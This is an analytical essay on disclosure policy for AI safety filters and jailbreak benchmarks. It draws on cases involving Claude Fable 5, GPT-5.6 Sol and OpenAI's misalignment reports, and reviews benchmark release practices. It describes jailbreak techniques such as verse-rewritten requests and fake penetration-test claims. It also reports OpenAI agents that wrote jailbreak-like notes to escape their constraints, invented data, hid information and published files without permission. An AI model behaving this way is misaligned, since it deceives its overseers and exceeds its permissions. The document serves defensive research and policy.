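A better test would use people who choose safety filters for their employers. Each participant would read reports on two filters, and the experimenters would decide at random whether one report included its filter's failures under adaptive attack. Participants would then say how honest each team seemed, how often they expected each filter to fail, and which filter they would buy. The last answer would be the best guide to whether publishing failures would reduce a developer's sales.

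## What happened when AI developers' weaknesses became public?

Until someone runs that experiment, we have to judge from what happened to developers whose weaknesses did become public. Four cases from 2025 and 2026, all involving Anthropic or OpenAI, have enough of a public record to compare. In three, testers got past safeguards meant to prevent misuse of a model. In the fourth, OpenAI's models misbehaved without anyone attacking them.

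### The challenge to Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic developed to stop its Claude models from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic trained them on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what the filters should allow and block. In February 2025, Anthropic reported that machine-written jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time against an unprotected model and 4.4% of the time against one with the filters. The filters raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. Invited testers had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an earlier version without finding a universal jailbreak.

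Anthropic then let the public attack a demonstration version. Participants had to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and they could change their approach whenever the filters blocked them. They sent more than 300,000 messages over an estimated 3,700 hours. Four people got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic announced the result itself and paid the winners $55,000.

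The announcement seems to have done Anthropic little harm beyond the expense of paying the prizes, and no government intervened. The company had chosen the questions and set the rules. Partway through the challenge, it offered prizes to the first person to get through all eight questions and the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The filters were also protecting a demonstration rather than a product that customers relied on.

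A successor followed in January 2026. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, testers made 198,000 attempts on it over more than 1,700 hours and found narrower jailbreaks but no universal one. This doesn't show that the new filters would withstand a public challenge. The 2025 filters had also passed a longer private test before the public found a universal jailbreak, although the two versions were not identical and some testers may accomplish far more in an hour than others.

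Attackers soon had better methods as well. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. CNAS reports that in April, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

### Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity, and released Fable 5 to the public with much stricter filters. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. A serious jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore give anyone with an account some of the abilities that Anthropic had reserved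 for its partners.

Anthropic had disclosed a weakness of Fable 5 in the model's system card, the document describing the model and its safety tests. According to CNAS, the card reported that AISI had taken hours to develop a jailbreak for single exchanges and days to extend it to multi-step tasks. Anthropic also said at launch that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible, and that its cautious filters would sometimes block harmless requests. On June 30, the company wrote that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It therefore either considered AISI's jailbreak too narrow to be universal or was counting only attacks on the released version.

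Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found another way past the filters. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed, mostly from unnamed sources. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, and at least five other companies had called by the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unexplained national security threat.

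At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter placing both models under export controls. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States, which affected many of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. CNAS notes that the government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model.

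### Two accounts of the Amazon report

The administration's complaint was largely about Anthropic's response. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and had dismissed the jailbreak as isolated. The source said the order would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. An official added that the administration did not see other models as national security threats, because they fell short of the standard Mythos had set. By that reasoning, the same jailbreak would have been tolerable in a weaker model.

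Anthropic initially called the weakness a potential narrow jailbreak and said it had received only "verbal evidence". After reviewing the report with Amazon and the government, it said the researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic said that many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It tested eight other models on the exploit demonstration, and all eight produced it.

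Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and took a similar view. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that people defending software would normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Moussouris is the only named outside expert in these accounts who had read it. However, it was Anthropic that showed it to her, and we don't know whether a reviewer chosen by the government would have agreed. (Her comments appeared the day after the order, so Anthropic already had the written report by then. Its remark about verbal evidence presumably referred to what the government had provided.)

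The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the researchers obtained nothing exceptional, but it doesn't show what someone else could have obtained with the same technique. The researchers may have picked easy vulnerabilities that any competent model would have found. To learn whether the technique gave access to Fable 5's full abilities, a tester would have to use it on tasks that weaker models fail. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its post includes no results from harder tasks.

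Anthropic also argues that the technique succeeded only on requests that the filters did not need to block. It sets its filters to stop some requests that are probably harmless, so that a disguised request has further to go before it reaches anything dangerous. The company calls these requests a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that works only on requests within the margin is a failure of the filter but may not help an attacker. If the invented team's filter had such a margin, some of its 150 misses would fall within it, and the miss rate alone would make the filter look more dangerous than it was.

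### The repair and its cost

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. To judge that figure, we would need to know how many attempts it is based on and whether the testers adapted the technique to the new filter. A persistent attacker could still expect to succeed occasionally, though Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help with an attack.

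The new filter blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic disclosed this but did not say how many more, so customers could not compare the benefit with the inconvenience. They had also been without Fable 5 for almost three weeks. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

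Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most powerful models, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint testing. Not all of this was clearly a burden, because some of it extended work Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years, and the company may have wanted a closer relationship anyway.

Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards before and after the repair. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic has described their view fairly, the department's own specialists thought highly of safeguards whose failure had led the government to restrict the model. They could still have supported the order, since even very strong safeguards might not be enough for a model this capable.

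CNAS published its judgement on June 26, while the models were still under control. It did not side with either party on how serious the jailbreak was, and considered the question unresolved. Its criticism was that the government had acted without a settled way of answering it. CNAS wanted officials to reproduce a reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and match their response to the danger. (CNAS and Anthropic each proposed a scale for grading that danger.)

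### Did the earlier admission help Anthropic?

There is little sign that Anthropic's earlier openness softened the administration's reaction. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times about the planned release and that the government had not objected. The system card had also described AISI's jailbreak, but the administration still imposed the export controls three days after the release.

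One reason may be that Anthropic had admitted to a different weakness. In the mock trials described earlier, an early admission helped because the defence disclosed the same damaging fact that the prosecutor was about to raise. Anthropic had disclosed one jailbreak and warned in general terms that people would find others. Amazon then reported a new one. Officials can't use a general warning to judge a particular report, and some may have taken Anthropic's warning as a sign that the company was too relaxed about jailbreaks.

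Officials also objected to what Anthropic did after Amazon's report, which a system card written beforehand could not have addressed. The company might have gained more from a published commitment on how quickly it would investigate a new jailbreak and when it would suspend access.

The admission may have worked better on other readers. CNAS used the AISI result in the system card to argue that jailbreaks are a normal feature of these models and that officials should ask how dangerous each one is. But CNAS could have made the same argument from the GPT-5.5 result, so we can't attribute much of that argument to the system card.

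The public record lacks most of the evidence needed to settle the question. It does not show whether the officials who made the decision had read the system card, what Amazon told them by phone, or how much weight they gave to the other companies' calls. We also do not know how the administration would have treated the same model if its system card had been less candid. It might have acted the same way, or it might have also complained of concealment and kept the controls in place longer.

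### GPT-5.6 Sol

A few weeks later, OpenAI published a more alarming finding about its own model. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated July 9, reports that AISI had tested the safeguards in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round so far. Some worked throughout long tasks such as discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits. AISI often needed only hours to develop the jailbreaks, and the jailbroken model appeared to keep its abilities on public tests of offensive cybersecurity. OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix each jailbreak by the launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

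The public learned of the finding from OpenAI. AISI's blog has posts on other OpenAI models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but lists none on the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in the GPT-5.6 family. We therefore depend on the developer's summary of an outside test, as we do for AISI's work on Fable 5.

Unlike a real attacker, AISI's testers could also read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, follow the conversation-monitoring model's reasoning, and see immediately how the filters had classified each attempt. An outsider would probably need much longer than a few hours. FAR.AI's testers, who used only static attacks, found no universal jailbreak for either Sol or Fable 5. Both results can be correct, but a reader who saw only FAR.AI's would have underestimated what a skilled and well-informed attacker could do.

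The GPT-5.6 card also includes a kind of test missing from the dispute over Fable 5. OpenAI tested the best universal jailbreak from its own automated search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's performance. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model at first solved 10.0% of the tasks, and after further repairs it solved none. The 0% result applies to one attack that OpenAI already knew about, and AISI's results are a good reason not to assume it holds for others.

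Judging by the published descriptions, AISI's jailbreaks of Sol were more serious than Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5. They worked on a wide range of requests and through entire tasks, and they left the model's abilities largely intact. Yet OpenAI released Sol to the public in July, and no export order followed. However, the US government had restricted early access to GPT-5.6, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* (2026). The commentator thezvi wrote in *GPT-5.6* (2026) that only those the White House had specifically approved could use the model at that stage.

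The government therefore intervened in both releases, but it intervened in OpenAI's before the public had come to rely on the model. Officials may also have considered Sol less dangerous. One had told Axios in June that other models fell short of Mythos, and OpenAI judged that Sol did not reach the highest level of cyber risk in its own framework. AISI had reported its jailbreaks to OpenAI over several rounds, so the company had time to fix them and describe the fixes alongside the failures.

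The official responses to AISI's two findings differed more than the findings did. In both cases, AISI broke the safeguards within hours, and the developer published the result in a system card. AISI's result did not stop Fable 5 from going on sale. The order came only after another company had warned officials about a model that was already public. This suggests that how and when officials learn of a weakness can matter as much as how bad it is, though one pair of models is very little evidence.

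### OpenAI's reports of misaligned behaviour

In the fourth case, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported on September 4, 2026, that they had found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers. People had edited the site only about 20 times in the previous decade. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the site's editing history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not made the episode public and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

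OpenAI wrote that it was "past time" to set standards for sharing misalignment incidents as well as the misalignment properties of its models. A property is a tendency that testers can measure. For example, the GPT-5.6 card reports that Sol tried to cheat in 12% of the samples in AISI's cybersecurity tests, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. An incident is a single occasion when a model did something it should not have done. Readers could not learn from the 12% figure that OpenAI's agents had filled somebody's website with posts.

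The company announced its framework later in September and published six cases from the previous several months of training and testing. The framework covers models that act without authorisation, coordinate with other models or try to evade oversight. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's model used 'jailbreak-like instructions' to ignore constraints* (2026), an unreleased research model put text resembling a jailbreak into its own notes, apparently to set aside its usual constraints. During training, Sol instructed itself to invent missing data. Another agent left itself a reminder to conceal information that did not match. A fourth worked out an answer with code, then put a file on the public internet without the user's permission so that it could cite an online source.

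These reports show other developers what to look for in their own models but, like a single working jailbreak, not how often it occurs. The six cases could be nearly everything OpenAI found or a small selection, and they could come from thousands of training runs or millions. OpenAI also decides which incidents to investigate and how to describe them. The company wrote that decisions about AI should draw on evidence that outsiders can examine for themselves, but its own six summaries only partly meet that standard.

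Press reaction was mixed. Before the framework appeared, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment Meltdowns* (2026) said the plan meant readers should expect more meltdowns. Hindustan Times led with the most dramatic of the six cases, in which a model wrote jailbreak-like notes, and linked the disclosures to industry leaders' calls for slower development. It also quoted Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, who called the programme a step in the right direction but noted that it remains internal and voluntary.

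An earlier disclosure by OpenAI drew a similar response from one reader. Commenting on the company's account of alignment problems in July, thezvi praised OpenAI for pausing internal use of a model and describing the problem in detail, but also argued that the behaviour pointed to a fundamental fault in how the models pursue their tasks. Ebersole and colleagues found the same pattern in their survey about scientists, where an admission improved people's opinion of the person who made it but not of the work.

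It is hard to tell how much the six reports harmed OpenAI, because the company was already under pressure over the wiki and over the July attack in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Any loss of trust in September could have come from those events. By reporting further incidents itself, OpenAI may have prevented outsiders from again exposing something it had kept quiet, but we cannot know whether they would have done so.

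### What differed between the cases

The table sets out the main differences.

| Case | How it became public | Most serious result | What outsiders could see | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | The public found it and Anthropic announced it | One universal jailbreak of a demonstration | Totals for messages, hours and successes | $55,000 in prizes |
| Fable 5 | Amazon reported it to officials | Disputed | Accounts from Anthropic, unnamed officials and one reviewer | 18 days of export controls, more false alarms |
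| GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI found it and OpenAI published it | Universal jailbreaks in every round | OpenAI's summary | No export order, though the government had already limited early access |
| Misalignment reports | OpenAI published them after outsiders exposed another incident | Agents that acted without permission or hid information | OpenAI's descriptions of its cases | Mixed press coverage |

The developer fared worst in the one case where somebody else reported the weakness to the authorities. This is weak evidence that companies should report their own failures first, because developers choose what they announce and when. Anthropic announced a failure it had invited, and OpenAI published AISI's jailbreaks after working to repair them. A company that volunteers only failures it can already manage will fare better than one whose failure comes out at a bad moment, even if it makes no difference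 who announces the failure.

Severity does not explain the differences well either. Sol's jailbreaks seem to have been broader than Amazon's, yet Anthropic suffered the heavier penalty. The comparison changes if severity means the worst thing a jailbroken model could do, because the administration considered Mythos more dangerous than any other model. Anthropic and the administration were partly arguing about how to measure severity, with Anthropic pointing to what the researchers had obtained and the administration to what the underlying model could do.

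Poor evidence may have made that argument worse. Readers knew how many people had tried the public challenge and how many had succeeded, but for Fable 5 they had competing descriptions of a report, and Anthropic published its comparison with weaker models more than two weeks after the order. If an independent group had run that comparison on June 11, officials might have acted differently, or they might have learned that the technique was more powerful than Anthropic believed.

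Politics is another possible explanation. The Pentagon had recently named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and ITPro reports that senior officials had clashed publicly with the company's leaders over AI regulation and the use of its technology for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. This history could have made officials quicker to believe the worst, or Anthropic slower to comply. But politics cannot fully explain what happened, because Amazon and other companies also raised the alarm, and Amazon did so despite its large investment in Anthropic. We cannot tell how the administration would have treated a company it liked better.

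These four cases prove little about the usual effect of admitting a weakness, because they were chosen for their prominence. Admissions that draw no reaction don't make the news, so well-known cases exaggerate how much reaction to expect. The four cases also involve only two companies, both American, and the two most serious official decisions came from the same administration within a few weeks. A fairer study would start from every system card that reported a failure and track what happened to each developer. It would include admissions such as OpenAI's report in the GPT-5.6 card that its monitoring system caught 80.6% of the high-risk cybersecurity examples in a deliberately difficult test.

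## When should the attacks be kept out of public release?

If Amazon had published the prompts it used on Claude Fable 5, outsiders could have judged how serious the jailbreak was, but attackers could also have used the prompts until Anthropic trained its new filter. A benchmark team faces the same choice with hundreds or thousands of prompts. It may want to keep them private to prevent misuse, or to stop developers from training their systems on the test. Teams often give both reasons, but each reason justifies withholding different material for a different length of time.

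The risk of misuse comes from prompts that work and that attackers don't already have. The hypothetical team had 60 successful prompts, so it has good reason to withhold those and any others that might work on a different assistant. That reason becomes weaker once developers fix the vulnerability or the prompts spread.

Researchers call a test contaminated when a system has already been trained on its questions. This can happen by accident, because companies train models on text from the internet, including public tests. A developer can also do it deliberately. Suppose a developer trains its assistant to refuse the team's 60 successful prompts and close variations on them. On the original test, the attack success rate falls from 6% to 0.5%. On 1,000 new prompts that the team writes in the same way, it falls only to 5%. Someone who saw only the first result would think the developer had removed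 more than nine-tenths of the weakness, when it had removed about a sixth.

To prevent contamination, the team would have to withhold all 1,000 prompts, including those that failed, for as long as it wants to use the test. It would also have to be careful about describing its judge, since developers who know how the judge works can tune a system to satisfy it.

A well-known attack can therefore still be worth withholding. Suppose 40 of the 60 successes came from a type of role-play that people have discussed on forums for years. Attackers would gain nothing if the team named it. But a developer who learned that it was in the test could train the assistant to refuse every request in that form, even harmless ones, and cut the attack success rate to 2%. Attackers could then switch to another well-known trick.

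Maple and colleagues took the attacks in version 1.0 of MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark from other people's public work, where attackers could find them too. They give both misuse and contamination as reasons for hiding which attacks they chose, but contamination is the stronger reason when the attacks are already public. It is also part of the reason they tested only open-weight models. Sending secret prompts to a company's hosted model gives the company a copy, whereas with open-weight models they could control who stored the prompts.

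### The case for release

In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) argued for publishing everything. Their benchmark includes a public archive of attack prompts, the models' responses and the judge's verdicts. They complained that researchers could not reproduce many earlier results because the original authors had withheld prompts or code.

Secrecy can make benchmark results hard to compare. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful requests as verse and tried them on 25 models. For comparison, they also sent 1,200 MLCommons requests in plain form, and their judges found 8.08% of the responses unsafe. The MLCommons draft of 2025 had reported 20.11% for plain requests. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that their judging was more conservative. However, MLCommons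 had not named the systems it tested, so the models may have differed, and newer models may have learned from the public requests. Running both judges on the same responses would help settle the question, but Bisconti and colleagues note that outsiders cannot fully reproduce the MLCommons judge.

Publication can also improve defences, because developers can train models to refuse published jailbreaks. After the JailbreakBench archive came out, one attack's success rate on OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5%, which Chao and colleagues think was probably due to safety patches. If so, the models became safer against that attack, but the prompts became less useful for testing them, since a low score might now mean only that OpenAI had seen the prompts.

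Chao and colleagues gave two further reasons for release. Most attack code was already public, and people could find most of the harmful information with a search engine. The second reason was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself, which a search engine can't do.

Some people also argue that secrecy mainly protects careless developers. Skilled attackers find jailbreaks for themselves, and The Indian Express reports that some people hoard them so that AI companies won't fix them. A developer that has ignored a weakness loses no customers if the public never hears of it. This is a good argument for disclosing weaknesses but a weaker one for publishing the prompts, because a published failure rate is enough to embarrass a developer, and the prompts would also reach people who could not have found them on their own.

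### Comparing jailbreaks with software vulnerabilities

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out a way to judge whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers gain little from knowledge they already have or cannot use. Those who gain most are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. For a jailbreak prompt this group is large, because using one may require only copying and pasting, whereas a general description of the method leaves the reader some work. Defenders gain if the publication tells them something new, a fix exists, and they can distribute it easily.

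Publishing a software vulnerability often helps defenders more than attackers. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the fault completely, and many programs update themselves over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a case from 2003, when a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Only replacing the whole lock system would fully fix the problem, so publication gave burglars a method and left many owners without an affordable defence.

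Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume that the disclosure practices of computer security would suit their field. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good in a significant share of cases. Their analysis deliberately leaves out the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress, so it isn't enough on its own to determine whether to publish.

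Shevlane and Dafoe's main examples were machine-generated text and voices, which exploit ordinary human trust. No software update can stop people from trusting a voice that sounds like a colleague's. A jailbreak exploits the model instead, and a company that hosts its own model can change it for every user at once. In this respect, jailbreaks are closer to software vulnerabilities than those examples are.

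But the repairs are usually worse than software patches. Anthropic's repair to Fable 5, for instance, made it block more harmless requests. Sometimes no good repair exists. The Indian Express describes how the security firm LayerX got Claude to attack a computer network by claiming to be testing the network's defences. Closing this loophole might also stop people who really are testing their defences. It was still open weeks after LayerX reported it.

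The comparison with software is weaker still for open-weight models. A developer can publish a corrected version, but it can't recall the copies people have downloaded or make anyone replace them, so a published jailbreak could keep working on those copies for years. There is less reason to keep it secret from people who have their own copy, because they can remove the safeguards altogether and don't need a jailbreak. The head of one AI security company told The Indian Express that people can now remove them from a phone, although doing so was very complicated a year earlier. A jailbreak prompt is more useful against a copy that someone else controls, such as a shop's customer-service assistant, or against a hosted model that shares the weakness.

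Many defenders don't need public release either. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that large technology companies are often the most likely to discover a weakness themselves, and a research team can also tell them privately. Secrecy is a greater problem for academics and small firms that build filters, because testers are less likely to send them the prompts.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the argument that publication does little harm because others have published similar work or soon will. Because every team could say the same, Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a good reply to a team that expects a rival to publish next month, but it is less convincing when the attack is already on a public website, because withholding another copy prevents very little misuse.

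### Release policies compared

JailbreakBench publishes prompts that have worked. FAR.AI's *ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) instead contains plainly harmful questions, including some about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which testers can combine with whatever attacks they want to study. The questions alone give an attacker little help, since most people who want to build a weapon can think of them. FAR.AI has been more careful with ways of disguising such questions, and its later leaderboard describes its attacks only in general terms.

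Other teams give access on request. SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, restricts access to its data and issues it in numbered versions, according to Maple and colleagues. In ADVERSA, the small study of multi-turn attacks, Owiredu-Ashley withholds the successful prompts but invites researchers to ask for them. He also withholds descriptions of two of the five harmful goals but offers summaries to verified safety researchers. However, he lists the language model that wrote the attacks among the materials he is releasing, which weakens the protection considerably because someone with that model could generate new attacks.

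AILuminate, the general safety benchmark from MLCommons, divides more than 24,000 prompts in each language between a public practice set and a hidden official test. Developers can see what kind of test to expect without seeing the official prompts. Comparing results on the two sets can also reveal contamination. If the sets are equally difficult and a system fails on 1% of the practice prompts but 5% of the official ones, it has probably learned from the practice set.

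Version 1.0 of the jailbreak benchmark has less of this protection because Maple and colleagues took its 264 requests from the practice set and hid only the disguised versions. If a developer had trained its model on the plain requests, the model would fail less often without attacks, which could make the increase under attack look larger. Maple and colleagues plan to use the hidden set in future.

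A team can also replace its prompts regularly. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, JBDistill, that uses existing attacks and four small open-weight models to generate a large pool of prompts, then selects those that work on the most of those models. On ten other models, the selected prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average, compared with 53.1% for a random selection from the pool. A team can run the process again once developers have had time to train on one set.

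Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues argue that this reduces the problem of contamination. But their main experiments test whether the prompts work on new models, not whether training on one set helps a model pass the next. A new set made from the same attacks and the same 200 harmful requests might closely resemble the old one. A team would also need to run some of the same models on both sets to tell whether a change in scores came from the models or the prompts.

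Bisconti and colleagues withheld their 20 handwritten poems, which succeeded 62% of the time, and printed a harmless one about baking a cake instead. But the paper's title names the method, and the 1,200 MLCommons requests, when a language model rewrote them as verse, still succeeded 43% of the time. Withholding the handwritten poems therefore probably prevents little misuse.

The table gives a rough judgement of how well each policy protects against the two risks.

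| Benchmark | Policy | Protection against misuse | Protection against contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Publishes requests, attack prompts, responses and judge | None | None |
| ClearHarm | Publishes plain harmful questions | Little needed | None |
| SORRY-Bench | Gives access to its data on request | Depends on who gets access | Some |
| ADVERSA | Gives prompts on request but releases the attacker model | Weak | Some |
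| AILuminate | Publishes a practice set and hides the official test | Little needed | Strong for the official test |
| JBDistill | Generates new prompts to replace old ones | None | Plausible but unproven |
| Adversarial poetry | Publishes the method and a harmless sample | Weak | Some |
| MLCommons v1.0 | Publishes types of attack, scoring rules and some results | Fairly strong | Strong for disguised prompts, weak for plain requests |

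### The MLCommons decision rule

Maple and colleagues explain in unusual detail how they decided what to publish. They treated every publication as irreversible, since nobody can withdraw a prompt once others have copied it. This rule favours caution in doubtful cases, because a team that withholds too much can still publish more later.

They also considered the worst realistic harm instead of the typical harm. Nearly everyone who reads a working prompt about weapons will do nothing with it, so the typical harm is close to zero. The worst realistic harm is that a capable group uses it. The harm has to be realistic because, with enough imagination, someone could connect almost any prompt to a disaster.

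For each kind of harm, Maple and colleagues asked how severe and widespread it could be, whether it could be reversed, and whether the content had any lawful use. They also considered how skilled the likely attackers were, and whether those attackers mainly lacked information or physical materials. If materials are the main obstacle, a model's answer matters less. Maple and colleagues give no weights or cut-off, so another team could consider the same factors and reach a different decision.

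Weapons that kill indiscriminately can cause catastrophic harm that is hard to contain, and attackers need specialised knowledge that a model might supply. Maple and colleagues expect to keep publishing only a combined failure rate for all the systems they test, because separate rates could show an attacker which system to try first.

Child-safety experts advised MLCommons that each system's results on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to this abuse, and MLCommons expects to publish such results in future versions of the benchmark. This is the only category in the benchmark whose content has no lawful purpose, which is a reason to keep the prompts and responses private, but a failure rate contains neither. Offenders could still use the rates to choose a system, so the decision to publish depends on the experts being right that the benefits outweigh this risk.

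### Results without margins of error

MLCommons has not yet published each system's results for the eleven kinds of harm or for each type of attack, because it could not provide margins of error in version 1.0. One of its member organisations had proposed that results this sensitive should include them, and MLCommons had adopted the condition. The decision was unrelated to concerns about misuse or contamination.

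The judge caused part of the difficulty. It labels each response only as safe or unsafe, with no measure of confidence, and it is often wrong. Maple and colleagues could have calculated a margin of error for the small sample, but it would not have accounted for the judge's mistakes.

The sample was also small, with 24 plain requests for each kind of harm. If a system gave no unsafe answers to those 24, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 12%. The attacks produced more responses, but these came from reworded versions of the same 24 requests, so they add less information than responses to new requests would. An organisation that used such figures to decide which system posed the greatest danger to children could easily choose the wrong one.

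MLCommons did not apply this standard to the overall grades, which it published for each named system even though they come from the same judge. The grades are less sensitive and use many more responses, which reduces the uncertainty from sampling but not from the judge's errors.

### Weak work and exaggerated danger

A team could also withhold its prompts to hide flaws in its work. Readers can often find such flaws without the prompts if the team publishes everything else. For instance, ADVERSA reports a jailbreak rate of 26.7%, based on four successes in 15 conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 55%. Owiredu-Ashley gives the counts and warns readers not to treat the result as a stable property of any model.

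The poetry study also contains visible errors. Bisconti and colleagues write that Anthropic's Claude models failed on 45–55% of the handwritten poems, but their table gives 10%, 35% and 45% for the three models. They also claim that poetry bypassed the safeguards of every model they tested, but GPT-5 nano gave no unsafe answers to the 20 poems, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsafe answers to the machine-written verse than to the plain requests.

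Turning a request into a poem can change its meaning, and without seeing the poems, readers cannot check whether each one still asks for what its label describes. The judges were told to count any compliant engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, even if the response contained no practical help, so a polite response to an obscure poem might count as a failure.

A team may be justified in withholding its prompts if it fears misuse, but it should still publish the number of attempts, the judge's error rates and its reasons for excluding responses. Readers should have less confidence in a result that depends on private prompts until someone independent has examined those prompts.

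Readers may also suspect that results are withheld because they would embarrass someone. One MLCommons author works at Google DeepMind, and Google made two of the eight systems. MLCommons did publish the overall grades of both, which counts against the suspicion. It has also promised to publish more detailed results once it can give margins of error, so readers can hold it to that.

A team can also make its work seem more important by calling it too dangerous to publish. In February 2019, OpenAI attracted press attention when it held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Shevlane and Dafoe recount how Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist, first criticised the delay because he thought such models were not dangerous. When he later defended the immediate release of his own team's model, he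 said that such models did pose dangers and that this was a reason for openness.

Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that delaying the model's release was futile. They showed that others could obtain such a model, but not that it was harmless. To judge whether a team is exaggerating the danger, readers need to know what harm it fears, who could cause that harm only with the withheld material, and what would persuade the team to release it. Maple and colleagues provide at least some of this information for weapons. When Bisconti and colleagues introduce their poems, they say only that they left out operational details for safety.

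## How can outsiders check results that rest on unpublished attacks?

A team that keeps its attacks private can still let outsiders check much of its work. The simplest way is a cryptographic commitment. For example, before running its test, a team with 1,000 prompts saves them in a file, adds a long random string called a salt, and runs the file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters called a hash. The team publishes the hash and keeps the file private. Changing a single letter in the file would produce a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the prompts. Months later, the team gives an auditor the file and the salt, and the auditor repeats the calculation to check that the result matches the published hash, which shows that the prompts haven't changed.

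The team could also hash each prompt separately, which would let it reveal a few prompts without revealing the rest. Each prompt would then need its own salt, because otherwise anyone could hash well-known jailbreaks and look for matches.

If the hashes match, the team did not remove awkward prompts or add easy ones after publishing the original hash. But a match doesn't show that the test was fair. The team could have chosen 1,000 weak attacks, or privately tried 5,000 prompts and kept the 1,000 that its filter handled best before publishing the hash. Publishing a hash takes almost no effort and reveals no attacks, so teams have little excuse for not doing it. The hash is more useful if it also covers the judge's instructions, the version of the system under test and the rule for excluding responses, since changing any of these can improve the result.

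### Samples and examples

An auditor with access to the prompts and responses can check the judge's labels by reading a random sample. Suppose the judge labelled 3% of the team's 1,000 responses wrongly. An auditor who checks 100 responses at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.97^100) of finding at least one error. If only 1% of the labels were wrong, the same audit would find no errors more than a third of the time.

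An auditor who finds errors in a small sample can only roughly estimate how common they are. Three wrong labels in 100, for example, are compatible with a true error rate of about 0.6% to 8.5%. A sample that size is enough to identify a very bad judge, such as one that wrongly flags a third of safe responses, but not to compare two good ones. At five minutes per response, the audit would take one person a little over eight hours.

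The calculation holds only if the auditor picks the items at random after the team has committed to them. Sampling works better for faults visible in a single item, such as a wrong label or a disguise that changes the meaning of a request. The auditor might notice that most of the sampled prompts use the same trick, but no sample can include a kind of attack that the team never tried.

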